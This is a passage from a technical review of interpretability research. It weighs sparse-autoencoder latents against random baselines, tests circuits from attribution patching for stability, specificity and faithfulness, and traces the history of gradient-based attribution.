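which has length 1 and a cosine of exactly 0.8 with $u$. Its cosine with the true feature is 0.6. In 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so 0.6 is an enormous amount of learned alignment. The encoder has no constraint at all, and can point straight at $w$ and fire whenever the feature is present.

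Tighter constraints show whether the autoencoder uses this freedom. The table gives results for decoders with uniformly drawn starting directions, including one that cannot move. The second column gives the largest possible cosine between a decoder direction and a feature at right angles to its starting direction.

| Minimum cosine with the start | Room to align with a new feature | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
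|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 1.00 (frozen) | 0 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

Korznikov and colleagues emphasise that editing and probing scores hardly fall as the minimum cosine rises from 0.8 to 0.95. But freezing the decoder completely lowers explained variance from 0.69 to 0.43 and eliminates most of the editing score's margin above 0.5. Small learned changes to the decoder seem to account for much of the performance, so the soft-frozen decoder is better described as a handicapped autoencoder than as a random one.

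This pattern does not hold for probing, where a completely frozen decoder scored slightly higher than any of the soft-frozen ones. Either the decoder's directions matter very little for this score or the score is too noisy to measure their effect.

The team also had a more direct reason to suspect that autoencoders learn little. When they trained an ordinary JumpReLU autoencoder, explained variance reached 0.80 after 5% of training, compared with 0.86 at the end, while most decoder directions had barely moved. This result does not establish what the remaining 95% of training adds, or whether it makes the latents more meaningful.

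### Comparisons with matched random latents

Another way to test latents is to compare them with a random baseline designed for the specific claim. Several recent studies do this, and the trained latents often clearly outperform the baseline.

*Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) compares terms, including biomedical ones, by the latents they activate. Its random dictionary had the same number of latents as the trained one and nearly the same average number active. On the biomedical tasks, the trained autoencoder's mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 when the correct match always comes first, was 0.10 to 0.13 higher. However, the two dictionaries were imperfectly matched, because the random one typically had only 50 latents active at once, and 11% of its latents never fired on the sample used to set the threshold.

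*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that a dictionary with a frozen decoder did markedly worse than trained ones on the indirect-object task, where Makelov and colleagues had tried to control GPT-2's answer by changing a few latents. The editing test in RAVEL trains a mask to find suitable latents, which may compensate for a poor dictionary. Allowing only a few changes makes it harder for a poor dictionary to do well.

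How selectively a feature responds can matter as much as whether it responds to text that matches its name. *SAE-Audit* (2026), a study of clinical-trial prediction, tested features on passages written to match their names and counted how often they responded. These counts did not distinguish autoencoder latents from neurons or random directions. A difference appeared when each feature was tested on passages written for a different feature's name. Neurons and random directions still responded to 36% to 66% of these mismatched passages, compared with 2% to 4% for the latents. The neurons and random directions had seemed to match their names partly because they responded to many passages whether or not they matched.

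Other results are less favourable to autoencoders. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders in a Structured Continuous Model* describes a small network that forecasts the volatility implied by option prices. The usual analysis found five stable families of concepts in the autoencoder's latents. When the researchers changed latents from each family and compared the effects with those of matched random latents, only one family clearly stood out. Its latents represented the relation between an option's strike price and the current market price, and had about 4.5 times the effect of random ones. Probes could still read several of the other concepts from the latents, so probing does not show whether a network's output depends on a concept it encodes. The model is tiny and works with financial data, so the proportion of one in five is not evidence about language models.

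Random baselines can also test whether two autoencoders agree more than chance would predict. Paulo and Belrose found that autoencoders trained on the same data with different random seeds shared only about 30% of their latents. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* compares such agreement with that between two random dictionaries. With limited training, reconstruction could appear to have converged while decoder similarity was within 1.5% of the random level. More training made the decoders more similar, but agreement in when the latents fired and what they did lagged behind.

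*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tests whether the effect of switching off a latent carries over to its closest match in an autoencoder trained with a different seed. In three settings with an image model, 54, 230 and 356 of 512 matched pairs passed, while none of 4,608 randomly permuted pairs did. The matching therefore finds real correspondences, though almost 90% of matched latents failed in one setting. As the paper notes, both autoencoders are fully trained in this comparison, so it does not isolate what training the decoder contributes.

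Comparing autoencoders by switching off latents can also mislead, because researchers usually do it at the token where a latent fires most strongly, and that token depends on the autoencoder. In *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, Noël (2026) trained six autoencoders from the same starting point with small differences in training. For any two of them, this token was the same for only 13.9% of latents in Gemma-2-2B, compared with 3.5% if it had been chosen at random from the places where each latent fires. Disagreement between autoencoders about a latent's effect accounted for 7.6% of the variance, and it fell to about zero when Noël measured all six at the same tokens.

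Noël also found that leaving out special tokens, such as the one that marks the start of a text, can reverse the result of a comparison on the same data. Dividing each effect by the size of the change made to the activation can also reverse it. Researchers rarely report whether they did either.

### When the true features are known

With a language model, nobody knows the correct latents, so a low score might reflect bad latents or a bad test. Korznikov and colleagues avoided this problem by generating artificial activations from 3,200 known features, each a random direction in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active in a typical example. They gave each autoencoder 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time, matching the data. They then measured the cosine similarity between each true feature and its closest latent. The best of 3,200 random directions would have a cosine of about a third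 by chance, so a value above 0.8 means the autoencoder really recovered the feature.

When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka (which trains nested dictionaries of different sizes) recovered almost none. BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200. Yet these three designs had an explained variance of about 0.67. TopK's result shows that the features could be recovered, but the other designs rebuilt the activations in a different way.

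When some features were far more common than others, as in real text, explained variance was 0.71. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three designs recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones. The failure is in the latents themselves. An autoencoder can reconstruct activations fairly well even when most of its latents point in the wrong directions.

It is less clear how far this applies to language models. The artificial features occur independently of one another, unlike real concepts. Korznikov and colleagues also tried a more structured artificial benchmark, where TopK again came closest to the true features. But on real activations the frozen versions of TopK were about as competitive as those of the other designs, so its success in the artificial test did not carry over. TopK's success may also depend on knowing the right number of active features. Lamsiyah and colleagues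 cite another artificial experiment in which TopK recovered 98.4% of the features when it kept 20 latents active but only 23.4% when it kept 50.

### Problems in the metrics

Researchers can also check the benchmarks themselves on data whose true features are known. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained 35 autoencoders on artificial data and compared their benchmark scores with how well their directions matched the true ones. Sparse probing scores tracked true quality reasonably well, with rank correlations between about 0.5 and 0.9 on most of the relevant tasks, but they could not separate good autoencoders from better ones. On simple tasks with 16 latents, almost every autoencoder was more than 99% accurate, although their average match with the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

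Two other benchmarks were much worse. One, which builds on the experiment in which Marks and colleagues removed gender-related latents from a classifier, scored a perfect dictionary, made from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones. At some settings, both benchmarks gave Gemma autoencoders lower scores the longer they were trained. A randomised baseline could easily do well on tests like these, and that would not be evidence about whether trained latents are meaningful.

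Chanin also scored one autoencoder repeatedly with different random seeds. On the usual single-latent probing test, two single scores must differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. The scores of 0.69 and 0.72 in Korznikov and colleagues' summary differ by less than this. Averaging over three seeds makes their scores less noisy, but differences between training runs add noise that Chanin's figure does not include. A larger version of the test, with 113 datasets instead of five, detects differences as small as 0.004.

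Much of the apparent tie between trained and randomised autoencoders therefore comes from the metrics. Heap and colleagues' explanation scores were high for latents that respond to single tokens, and entropy separated the models where those scores did not. Some of Korznikov and colleagues' editing scores were barely higher than those for an edit that does nothing. On narrower tests with matched comparisons, trained latents often did much better than randomised ones.

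A dictionary can beat a random one and still have incorrect latents or be a poor choice for a particular task. In the tests on artificial data, autoencoders achieved good reconstruction with wrong directions, and autoencoders trained with different seeds learn mostly different latents. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* tested them on detecting concepts in a model's activations under difficult conditions, such as scarce or mislabelled data. According to Chanin's summary, classifiers that used latents did worse than ordinary logistic regression.

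Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not of the method itself. They recommend training all three frozen baselines alongside any new design and reporting the difference on each metric separately. They have not yet done this for transcoders, which supply the latents in most attribution graphs, and they do not assume that transcoders would show the same differences.

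## Do circuits found by attribution survive tests of stability, specificity and ranking?

Circuits found by attribution often fail at least one of these tests. Resampling the prompts can change many of a circuit's edges, and removing one task's circuit can harm performance on another task as much as on its own. The usual faithfulness score sometimes ranks a circuit higher than one that reproduces more of the model's behaviour. However, some of the worst results come from circuits that were very small or barely worked before testing.

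### Changing the prompts

Researchers find a circuit using a sample of prompts for the task, often about 100. A different sample of the same kind should give much the same circuit. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) tested this in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* by treating a circuit as a statistical estimate, which varies from sample to sample like the average height of 100 people.

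They first measured the effects of single edges in GPT-2 Small with real patches, which ruled out gradient errors. An edge's effect still varied a lot from prompt to prompt, with a standard deviation often close to half its mean. When they estimated the same effects with edge attribution patching (EAP), the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

An average over many prompts can still be reliable despite such variation. If the standard deviation equals the mean, the average over 100 prompts has a standard error of only 10% of the mean. But a discovery method either keeps or drops each edge, so a small error can move an edge near the cut-off into or out of the circuit.

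To see how much this matters, Méloux and colleagues drew 100 new datasets from the original prompts by sampling with replacement (bootstrapping) and ran EAP-IG on each. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in either, so two ten-edge circuits that share eight edges have an overlap of 8/12, or 0.67. They repeated the test with newly generated prompts and with paraphrases. Each table cell gives the average overlap, then the circuit error, which is the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's.

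| Model and task | Resampled prompts | New prompts | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, indirect object | 0.67, 0.11 | 0.88, 0.03 | 0.89, 0.01 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, indirect object | 0.39, 0.66 | 0.86, 0.15 | 0.88, 0.16 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, indirect object | 0.34, 0.69 | 0.76, 0.22 | 0.74, 0.18 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, years | 0.42, 0.21 | 0.74, 0.24 | 0.64, 0.22 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, years | 0.33, 0.21 | 0.51, 0.18 | 0.85, 0.17 |
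| GPT-2 Small, verb agreement | 1.00, 0.08 | 1.00, 0.06 | not tested |
| Llama-3.2-1B, verb agreement | 0.66, 0.80 | 0.80, 0.77 | not tested |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, verb agreement | 0.69, 0.75 | 0.77, 0.74 | not tested |

The average overlap is 0.56 for resampled prompts, 0.79 for new prompts and 0.80 for paraphrases. Oddly, resampling the same prompts changes the circuit more than replacing them with new ones. For the Llama models on the indirect-object task, the circuit error also differs widely between the two experiments. The experiments probably differed in something besides the sampling, such as the original dataset or the size of the circuits, so the lowest overlaps are not a reliable measure of sampling noise.

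### Changing the settings

Méloux and colleagues also kept the prompts fixed and changed the method. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, they compared seven versions of the method that differed in how they estimated effects, combined scores across prompts or replaced activations. They measured each circuit's overlap with the median of the seven. The lowest overlap was 0.07 on the indirect-object task and 0.09 on the task with years.

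These circuits are very small. Those for the indirect-object task have 3 to 12 edges, and swapping one edge of a three-edge circuit reduces its overlap with the original to 0.5. They also disagreed with the full model on 69% to 82% of prompts. Their low overlap is therefore weak evidence about the stability of circuits that do reproduce the model's behavior.

The team varied several settings at once for GPT-2 Small on the task with years. The resulting 330 circuits together used only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges. About half of the 464 appeared in at least 10% of the circuits, 94 appeared in at least 30%, and only a handful appeared in more than 80%. The edge from the layer-10 MLP block to the output was in 92% of the circuits. Most settings seem to find the same small core of edges, along with others that vary from circuit to circuit. The overlap measure counts all edges equally, so it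 can't distinguish a change in the core from a change in the other edges.

Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting the average overlap across at least 100 bootstrap samples, and tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Only one of the eight combinations in the table, GPT-2 Small on verb agreement, meets that minimum.

Instability can come from the model rather than the attribution method. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, treats it as a property of the model. Sun divided addition problems into 64 groups by the number of digits in each operand, scored every edge of Gemma-2-2B for each group, and compared the rankings. The groups formed about five clusters, with separate ones for problems where the first number is longer and problems where the second is. The model's accuracy also changed when the longer number moved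 from first to second place, sometimes by more than 20 percentage points. A model that had learned a general method for addition should treat both orders alike, so the different circuits may accurately reflect real differences in how the model handles these problems. A researcher can separate the two explanations by checking whether circuits differ more between groups than between samples from the same group.

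### What a certified circuit guarantees

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, build stability into the search. They delete each example from the dataset with probability $p$, run an ordinary discovery method on what remains, and repeat this 1,000 times. If a component appears in more than a share $\tau$ of the resulting circuits, they certify it as part of the circuit. If it is absent from more than that share, they certify it as outside the circuit. Otherwise the method abstains, and the component is left out of the final circuit.

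With 99.9% confidence, a certified decision holds for every dataset within $r$ edits of the original, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one example:

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

An edit that replaces one example has no effect on the subsamples that delete that example, which are a share $p$ of the total. One edit can therefore change a component's vote by at most $1 - p$, and $r$ edits can change it by at most $1 - p^r$. A vote that starts above $\tau$ stays above one half if $p^r \ge 1.5 - \tau$. The main image experiments use $p = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$, so the guarantee covers only one edit. One edit could lower a vote from 0.95 to 0.55, and two could lower it to 0.31.

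The proof guarantees that the majority vote will hold, but not that it will still meet the 0.95 threshold. If rerunning the procedure on the edited dataset lowered a component's vote to 0.55, the component would keep its majority but the method would abstain. The second run can therefore produce a different circuit, although Anani and colleagues state the result as if it could not.

In their language experiments on GPT-2 Small, the guarantee covers 8 to 59 edits to a dataset of only 100 prompts. They got these large numbers by setting $p$ to 0.95 or 0.99. At 0.99, a subsample contains one prompt on average, so an edge is certified only if EAP-IG selects it from almost any prompt. On all three tasks, the certified circuits were as accurate as ordinary EAP-IG circuits on new prompts of the same kind, and had 38% to 75% fewer edges.

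The gains on images are harder to interpret, because each class's circuit is tested only on images of that class. A circuit that labelled every image "crocodile" would score 100% on crocodiles. On photographs chosen because they fool classifiers, the certified circuits were 94% accurate, compared with 60% for ordinary circuits and 7% for the full network. Scores so far above the full network's are evidence that the circuits favour their classes, but not that they reproduce what the network does.

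The certificate also covers only changes to the dataset, while the discovery method and its settings stay fixed. It would apply equally to a method that made the same mistake on every subsample.

### One circuit for many tasks

Another drawback of choosing components that recur on nearly every prompt is that some may recur only because the model needs them regardless of the task. Li and Subramani tested for this in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. Their six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, the indirect-object task, multiple-choice questions about colours, and an easier and a harder set of school science questions.

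Each example's circuit consisted of the 10% of attention heads and MLP blocks with the highest scores. Each task's circuit consisted of every component that appeared in at least half of the task's 1,000 example circuits. The task circuit covered a median of 88.6% of an example's circuit with EAP-IG and 78.4% with RelP. By this measure, circuits made of whole components are fairly consistent across examples.

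Li and Subramani tested whether the circuits matter by setting each circuit's components to zero and measuring accuracy on 200 new examples. Removing any large set of components lowers accuracy somewhat, so they compared each circuit with a random set from outside it, matched in size and in the mix of heads and MLP blocks. Removing the circuit lowered accuracy clearly more than removing the random set on every task except Boolean logic.

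The circuits did much worse when the comparison was another task's circuit. With EAP-IG, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing one of the other five did on average. With RelP, the gap was 5.4 points.

Much of this has to do with MLP blocks. Gemma-2-2B has 234 components, of which 26 are MLP blocks, and the top 10% is about 23 components. In the two Gemma models, more than 93% of the components in the EAP-IG circuits were MLP blocks, so a circuit included most of the model's MLP blocks. Circuits like these will overlap for any two tasks, and removing one would probably ruin the model's performance on every task. An exactly matched control also seems impossible, because too few MLP blocks remain outside the circuit.

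Overlap between circuits does not fully explain the low specificity. For pairs of tasks, Li and Subramani removed the components that belonged to one task's circuit but not the other's. Removing those specific to addition eliminated 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For the remaining five tasks, the removal hurt the other tasks about as much as the task itself, or more.

Circuits of individual neurons had the opposite problem, as they were specific to their task but inconsistent across examples. With EAP-IG, removing a task's own neurons lowered accuracy by 29.4 points more than removing another task's neurons. With RelP, the difference was 26.8 points. But the task circuit covered a median of only 3.9% of the neurons in an individual example's circuit with EAP-IG, and 4.5% with RelP. The indirect-object task was an exception to this specificity, because removing its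 neuron circuit didn't affect accuracy. In Gemma-2-2B, circuits made of sparse autoencoder latents were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent.

Overlap between tasks might also reflect how models work. Some earlier researchers took it as evidence that related tasks use the same algorithm. Li and Subramani found heavy overlap even between addition and science questions, which makes a shared algorithm less likely, but they allow that models may reuse general operations that are worth studying in their own right. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six EAP-IG circuits. Fourteen were MLP blocks and three were heads, one of which mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text. In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang and colleagues found that early attention layers served most tasks while later layers contained circuits for narrower families of tasks, which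 offers some independent support for the reuse of general operations.

Guided Backprop has a similar fault, since it produces nearly the same map for every class. A circuit that is nearly the same for every task cannot explain how the model does any particular task, even if the model depends on that circuit.

### Different methods find different circuits

EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task have an average overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks average 0.56. So an EAP-IG circuit for addition will tend to overlap more with an EAP-IG circuit for science questions than with a RelP circuit for addition. For neurons, the overlap between the two methods is 0.16. The methods' scores for all components on the same example have an average rank correlation of only 0.36, so the 10% cut-off doesn't fully explain the low overlap between them.

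Saliency methods disagree too. In Binder and colleagues' occlusion test, relevance propagation beat gradient times input, so the two methods must have picked different image patches. The disagreement is easier to investigate with circuits. EAP-IG and RelP are both meant to estimate the effect of activation patching, so a researcher can run the actual patches on the components that only one of them selected. This would show which method estimates individual effects better, but comparing the two sets of components as a whole requires another measure, normally faithfulness.

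### When faithfulness picks the worse circuit

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether faithfulness scores can identify the better of two circuits that a researcher has already found. Their main faithfulness score uses KL divergence to compare the next-token probabilities of the circuit and the full model on 100 prompts. They measure behaviour as the share of another 100 prompts on which the circuit gives the same answer as the full model or, on the task with years, names a late enough year. They count a pair as misranked if the two measures rank the circuits in opposite orders.

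They ran four discovery methods up to 30 times each on four language tasks and made every circuit the same size as the one researchers had found by hand. The methods were EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and Edge-SP, which learns by optimisation which edges to keep. They then compared pairs of circuits from the same method and task. The table gives the percentage of misranked pairs and, in brackets, the average loss in behaviour, in percentage points, from following the faithfulness score in those pairs. The columns differ in what replaces the activations outside the circuit when computing faithfulness.

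| Method | Activations from other prompts | Average activations | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9 (1.8) | 23.1 (2.6) | 44.1 (4.1) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4 (1.1) | 46.2 (1.5) | 37.6 (1.4) |
| ACDC | 20.6 (0.9) | 25.2 (1.3) | 39.9 (1.4) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2 (2.0) | 18.8 (4.3) | 42.9 (11.8) |

Tossing a coin would misrank half of the pairs if there were no ties. Using activations from other prompts (resampling) misranks far fewer, while using zeros misranks close to half.

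The losses under resampling are small. Geng and colleagues ran each test prompt with three sources of replacement activations, so if each prompt has one answer, a loss of 1.1 points is about three of 300 runs. Many of the misranked circuits are therefore nearly equal in quality, and choosing the wrong one makes little difference. Such near-ties are especially likely with EAP-IG, whose circuits matched the model's answer about 98% of the time on the indirect-object task and were 99.7% accurate on the task with years.

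Some misranking would occur even if both measures worked perfectly, because they measure different things. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.51 and "John" 0.49. A circuit that gives 0.49 and 0.51 gets the answer wrong, even though its KL divergence from the full model is less than 0.001. A circuit that gives 0.90 and 0.10 gets the answer right but has a divergence of about 0.49. Geng and colleagues acknowledge this and also tested scores based on the differences in logits and in probabilities. All three scores ranked the worse circuit higher in 8.5% of comparisons, and in 0.9% the loss was at least 5 points.

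The measure of behaviour always uses resampling, so when faithfulness with zeros disagrees with it, the result depends partly on the assumption that resampling is the better test. Some evidence supports that assumption. In ten small models that researchers had trained to contain known circuits, those circuits matched the full model's answers at least 97% of the time under resampling. But the hand-found circuit for the Python documentation task matched the full model's answers only 34% of the time. Either that circuit is poor or resampling underrates it, and we can't determine which from this measure.

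### Unnatural inputs

Geng and colleagues attribute the misranking to context distortion. The test replaces the signals that a circuit's components normally receive from the rest of the model, so a circuit may score well because it works with the replacements rather than because it does what the model does.

They tested this on 100 misranked pairs in which the loss was at least 0.5 points and faithfulness gave the same wrong ranking on both sets of prompts. For each pair, they restored some of the signals outside the circuits to the values the full model computes on the same prompt. They tried up to 50 random selections, ranging from 5% to 80% of the groups of connections, to find one that reversed the ranking. In 96 of the 100 pairs, at least one successful selection also corrected the ranking on new prompts. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups was enough.

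The smallest restorations are the best evidence that a few missing signals can determine which circuit looks more faithful. The figure of 96 is less striking because each case had many chances to succeed and some selections restored most of the missing signals. A useful control would apply the same search to pairs that faithfulness had ranked correctly. If the search reversed those rankings just as often, faithfulness rankings would be fragile in general, and the errors would not be due to the original replacements in particular.

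Occlusion tests of saliency maps have the same weakness, because covering or blurring pixels also creates unnatural inputs. Replacing activations with zeros is like painting patches grey, and replacing them with averages is like blurring. Resampling is more like pasting in patches from other photographs, which are natural individually but not in combination. This may explain why Geng and colleagues could reverse 49 of the 50 cases in which faithfulness was measured with resampling.

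The problem is in one respect worse for circuits, because a faithfulness test of a small circuit replaces nearly everything in the model outside it, while an occlusion test usually changes a limited part of the photograph.

### A dead salmon and a null hypothesis

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of the brain that appeared to respond to the emotions in the photographs. The researchers had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some regions passed by chance.

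In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues argue that interpretability needs similar safeguards. They treat an explanation as an estimate that a method produces from limited data. Like any estimate, it needs a measure of uncertainty and a null hypothesis, meaning a specific account of what the method would find if there were nothing to explain.

Their basic test repeats the whole analysis on $B$ copies of the network with random weights. If $k$ of these copies score at least as high as the trained network, the p-value is

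$$\hat p = \frac{1 + k}{B + 1}$$

They tried the test on simple classifiers that use activations from the language model BERT to predict whether a film review is positive. The classifiers clearly beat random guessing at every layer, but they weren't significantly better at any layer than classifiers trained on 20 random copies of BERT. Classifiers that identify parts of speech did pass at the middle layers, so the test doesn't reject everything.

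With 20 random copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05. Testing each of BERT's 12 layers would take at least 239 copies after a standard correction for multiple tests, which the salmon study showed was necessary. Testing each of GPT-2 Small's 32,491 edges would take about 650,000, so the method is practical for circuits only when the whole circuit gets a single score.

Choosing that score is also difficult. A random network can't do the task, so the denominator of the usual faithfulness ratio is close to zero and the ratio means little. Comparing against random circuits of the same size in the trained model avoids this problem, but it tests a weaker null hypothesis, that the choice of components doesn't matter. Méloux and colleagues themselves consider beating a random network a very low bar.

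They think the deeper problem is that the data may not single out one explanation. To make this precise, they require a researcher to specify which questions an explanation $e$ should answer, what form it may take, and how to measure its errors. Its quality is then its average error over the questions:

$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[D(\text{true answer to } q,\ \text{answer from } e)\big]$$

where $q$ is a question, such as what happens to the output if a researcher removes a particular head, and $D$ measures the error. The problem is identifiable if only one explanation has the lowest average error.

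Suppose either of two heads, A and B, can produce the answer alone. If the only test is whether a circuit can do the task with the rest of the model removed, a circuit with just A and a circuit with just B do equally well. Removing only A from the full model rules out the first circuit, because it predicts failure and the model's answer doesn't change. Removing only B rules out the second in the same way, which leaves the circuit with both heads. More varied interventions can therefore make the correct circuit identifiable, although they take more computation.

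This framework also makes some disputes about ranking easier to state. Replacing activations with zeros tests something different from replacing them with activations from other prompts, so the best circuit may differ between the two. Researchers should decide in advance what they want to test, and report how the circuit does on the other tests.

Measuring uncertainty can take little compute, because discovery methods that average scores over examples can store each example's score once and recombine the scores. Anani and colleagues used this shortcut to find an image circuit from 1,000 subsamples in 2.4 seconds, compared with 1.0 second for a single run. A researcher could publish how often each edge appears across resamples instead of a single list of edges. Tests on random networks take more compute because each network needs new scores, and comparisons between tasks require prompts for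 every task.

Resampling measures how much an estimate varies but does not detect bias. Attribution patching can miss a saturated component in every sample and still give stable results, so researchers also need to patch some low-scoring components directly.

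## Did the two communities' methods ever separate?

The two communities' formulas never separated. Researchers multiplied activations by gradients inside networks before 2018 and continued to do so afterwards. This contradicts a common account, according to which the 2018 sanity checks discredited saliency maps, and researchers concerned with AI safety then left attribution to explainable AI and built mechanistic interpretability on other methods. The communities did come to read and cite different work. Their standards of evidence also diverged for a few years, because mechanistic researchers relied more on interventions but were slow to adopt randomised baselines.

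### Where the account comes from

The best evidence for a deliberate break comes from Chris Olah, who coined the term "mechanistic interpretability". *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a history of the term, reprints two of his posts on its origin. Many of his colleagues at Google Brain were deeply sceptical of saliency maps, and one senior colleague dismissed all interpretability research because of them. Olah wanted a name that would persuade such people to reconsider the subject.

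The posts date from 2024, several years after the events, and explain the choice of a name. They do not show that Olah stopped using attribution. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, Bereska and Gavves (2024) make a stronger claim about methods, that attribution neglects a model's internal architecture. This is a fair criticism of pixel maps, but researchers had been using attribution to score the internal parts of networks for years.

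### Scores for internal parts, 2016 to 2019

An early version came from research on making networks smaller. In *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* (2016), Molchanov and colleagues wanted to remove the feature maps that an image classifier needed least. To avoid removing each one in turn, they estimated the effect on the loss $C$ from a first-order Taylor expansion:

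$$|\Delta C| \approx \left| a \, \frac{\partial C}{\partial a} \right|$$

where $a$ is the activation. This is the absolute value of gradient times input, with part of a hidden layer in place of a pixel. Molchanov and colleagues also removed feature maps one at a time and compared the resulting ranking with the estimated one. Kramár and colleagues tested attribution patching in much the same way eight years later.

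Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018), in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, used the same product to explain an image classifier, some months before the sanity checks appeared. They doubted that pixels were the right things to score, because a pixel's meaning depends on the pixels around it and its value changes with the photograph's brightness. So they asked whether a floppy ear that a hidden layer had detected mattered for the answer "Labrador retriever", rather than whether the colour of a pixel there did. They also scored the effects of one hidden layer on another.

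They already knew that attribution methods were in doubt, and discussed whether their own scores could be trusted. A nonlinear function's output may depend on interactions between its inputs, which separate scores for each input can misrepresent. They argued that attribution between adjacent layers was still well justified, because the mapping there is essentially linear. For layers further apart, they offered only their experience that scores for high-level features had been more consistent than scores for pixels. Attribution graphs later extended the argument from linearity by making the direct effects between latents exactly linear.

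In the same year, Dhamdhere and two of the inventors of integrated gradients, Sundararajan and Yan, extended the method to hidden units in *How Important Is a Neuron?*. The new score, conductance, measures how much of the output's change passes through a unit $y$ as the input moves from the baseline to its actual value:

$$\text{Cond}_y = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial y} \, \frac{dy}{d\alpha} \, d\alpha$$

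Suppose a neuron rises from 0 to 3 in the first half of the path, while the output's slope with respect to it is 1. In the second half, the neuron stays at 3, and changes in other neurons reduce the slope to 0. Conductance gives the neuron a score of 3, because the neuron changed only while the slope was 1. EAP-IG would give it $3 \times 0.5 = 1.5$, because it multiplies the neuron's total change by the average slope. Unlike EAP-IG scores, conductances in a layer add up to the output's total change, provided that nothing bypasses the layer.

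Michel, Levy and Neubig applied the pruning formula to transformers in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019). They multiplied each attention head's output by the gradient of the loss, took the absolute value and averaged it over many examples, which they noted was equivalent to the method of Molchanov and colleagues. They could remove about 40% of the heads in BERT, starting with the lowest scores, with no noticeable loss of performance. They wanted to save computation, but apart from the absolute value, their score for a single example is the same as the one attribution patching gives a head when it uses zero in place of the activation from the other prompt.

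### Reading the weights instead

*Zoom In* (2020), the essay that launched research on circuits in image models, does not discuss saliency maps or cite the 2018 tests. In it, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues instead looked directly at the weights between neurons and tried to read an algorithm from them. For example, a neuron that detects curves gets positive weights from earlier neurons that detect curves in a similar orientation, and negative weights from those that detect the opposite orientation. This analysis needs neither a gradient nor a particular input, so it is the best example of a departure from attribution.

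Circuits researchers also asked for a different kind of evidence. They complained that interpretability had no shared way to evaluate results, and proposed treating claims about circuits as falsifiable, as in natural science. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of changing its weights. For the curve detectors, they offered seven lines of evidence, including an attempt to rebuild the detectors by setting all the weights by hand.

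Critics of saliency maps wanted much the same thing. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, also from 2020, uses saliency maps and single-neuron studies as its two examples of research that relied too much on intuition and too little on testable hypotheses.

Later that year, Olah and Cammarata also helped write *Understanding RL Vision*, which relies heavily on attribution. The team studied a network that plays CoinRun, a video game in which the player dodges obstacles to reach a coin. They scored the features in one hidden layer by their influence on the network's estimate of its chance of success. To test the results, they edited the weights by hand so that the network would no longer respond to the feature for buzzsaws. The share of levels it lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while its losses to other causes hardly changed.

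The attribution had therefore found something the network used. But when the team made the buzzsaws invisible, the unedited network lost 32.20% of levels to them, so the edit had only about 40% of the effect of hiding them. The network evidently had other ways to detect buzzsaws, as the paper acknowledges. So within a year of *Zoom In*, some of the same people were using attribution to find features and weight edits to check them.

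### How attribution patching began

Nanda developed attribution patching at Anthropic in February and March 2022 and published a post about it the following year. In the acknowledgements, he thanks Olah for suggesting gradient-based approximations. Olah thus helped bring gradient attribution into the study of circuits in language models, although he had coined a term to distance circuits from saliency maps.

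In the post's related work section, Nanda credits earlier work on both activation patching and gradients. For activation patching, he cites a 2020 study of gender bias in language models, which compared prompts such as "The nurse washed" and "The doctor washed" and swapped the activations of single components between them. For gradients, he names integrated gradients as a favourite and notes that people normally apply it to inputs but that it transfers easily to a model's internals. He also credits *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* with treating hidden activations as worth studying for their own sake.

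Nanda knew of no earlier work that used gradients to approximate patches between matched prompts. This narrow claim may well be right, since the pruning methods compared an activation with zero. But his related-work section leaves out the 2018 sanity checks, as well as the pruning papers and conductance, whose formulas are very close to his.

One of the post's variants uses no corrupted prompt. It multiplies each attention weight by the gradient with respect to that weight, which is plain gradient times input. Another variant scores the connections between components, as edge attribution patching did later in 2023. Nanda also suggested holding attention patterns fixed during the backward pass to make each head linear, a technique that attribution graphs use too.

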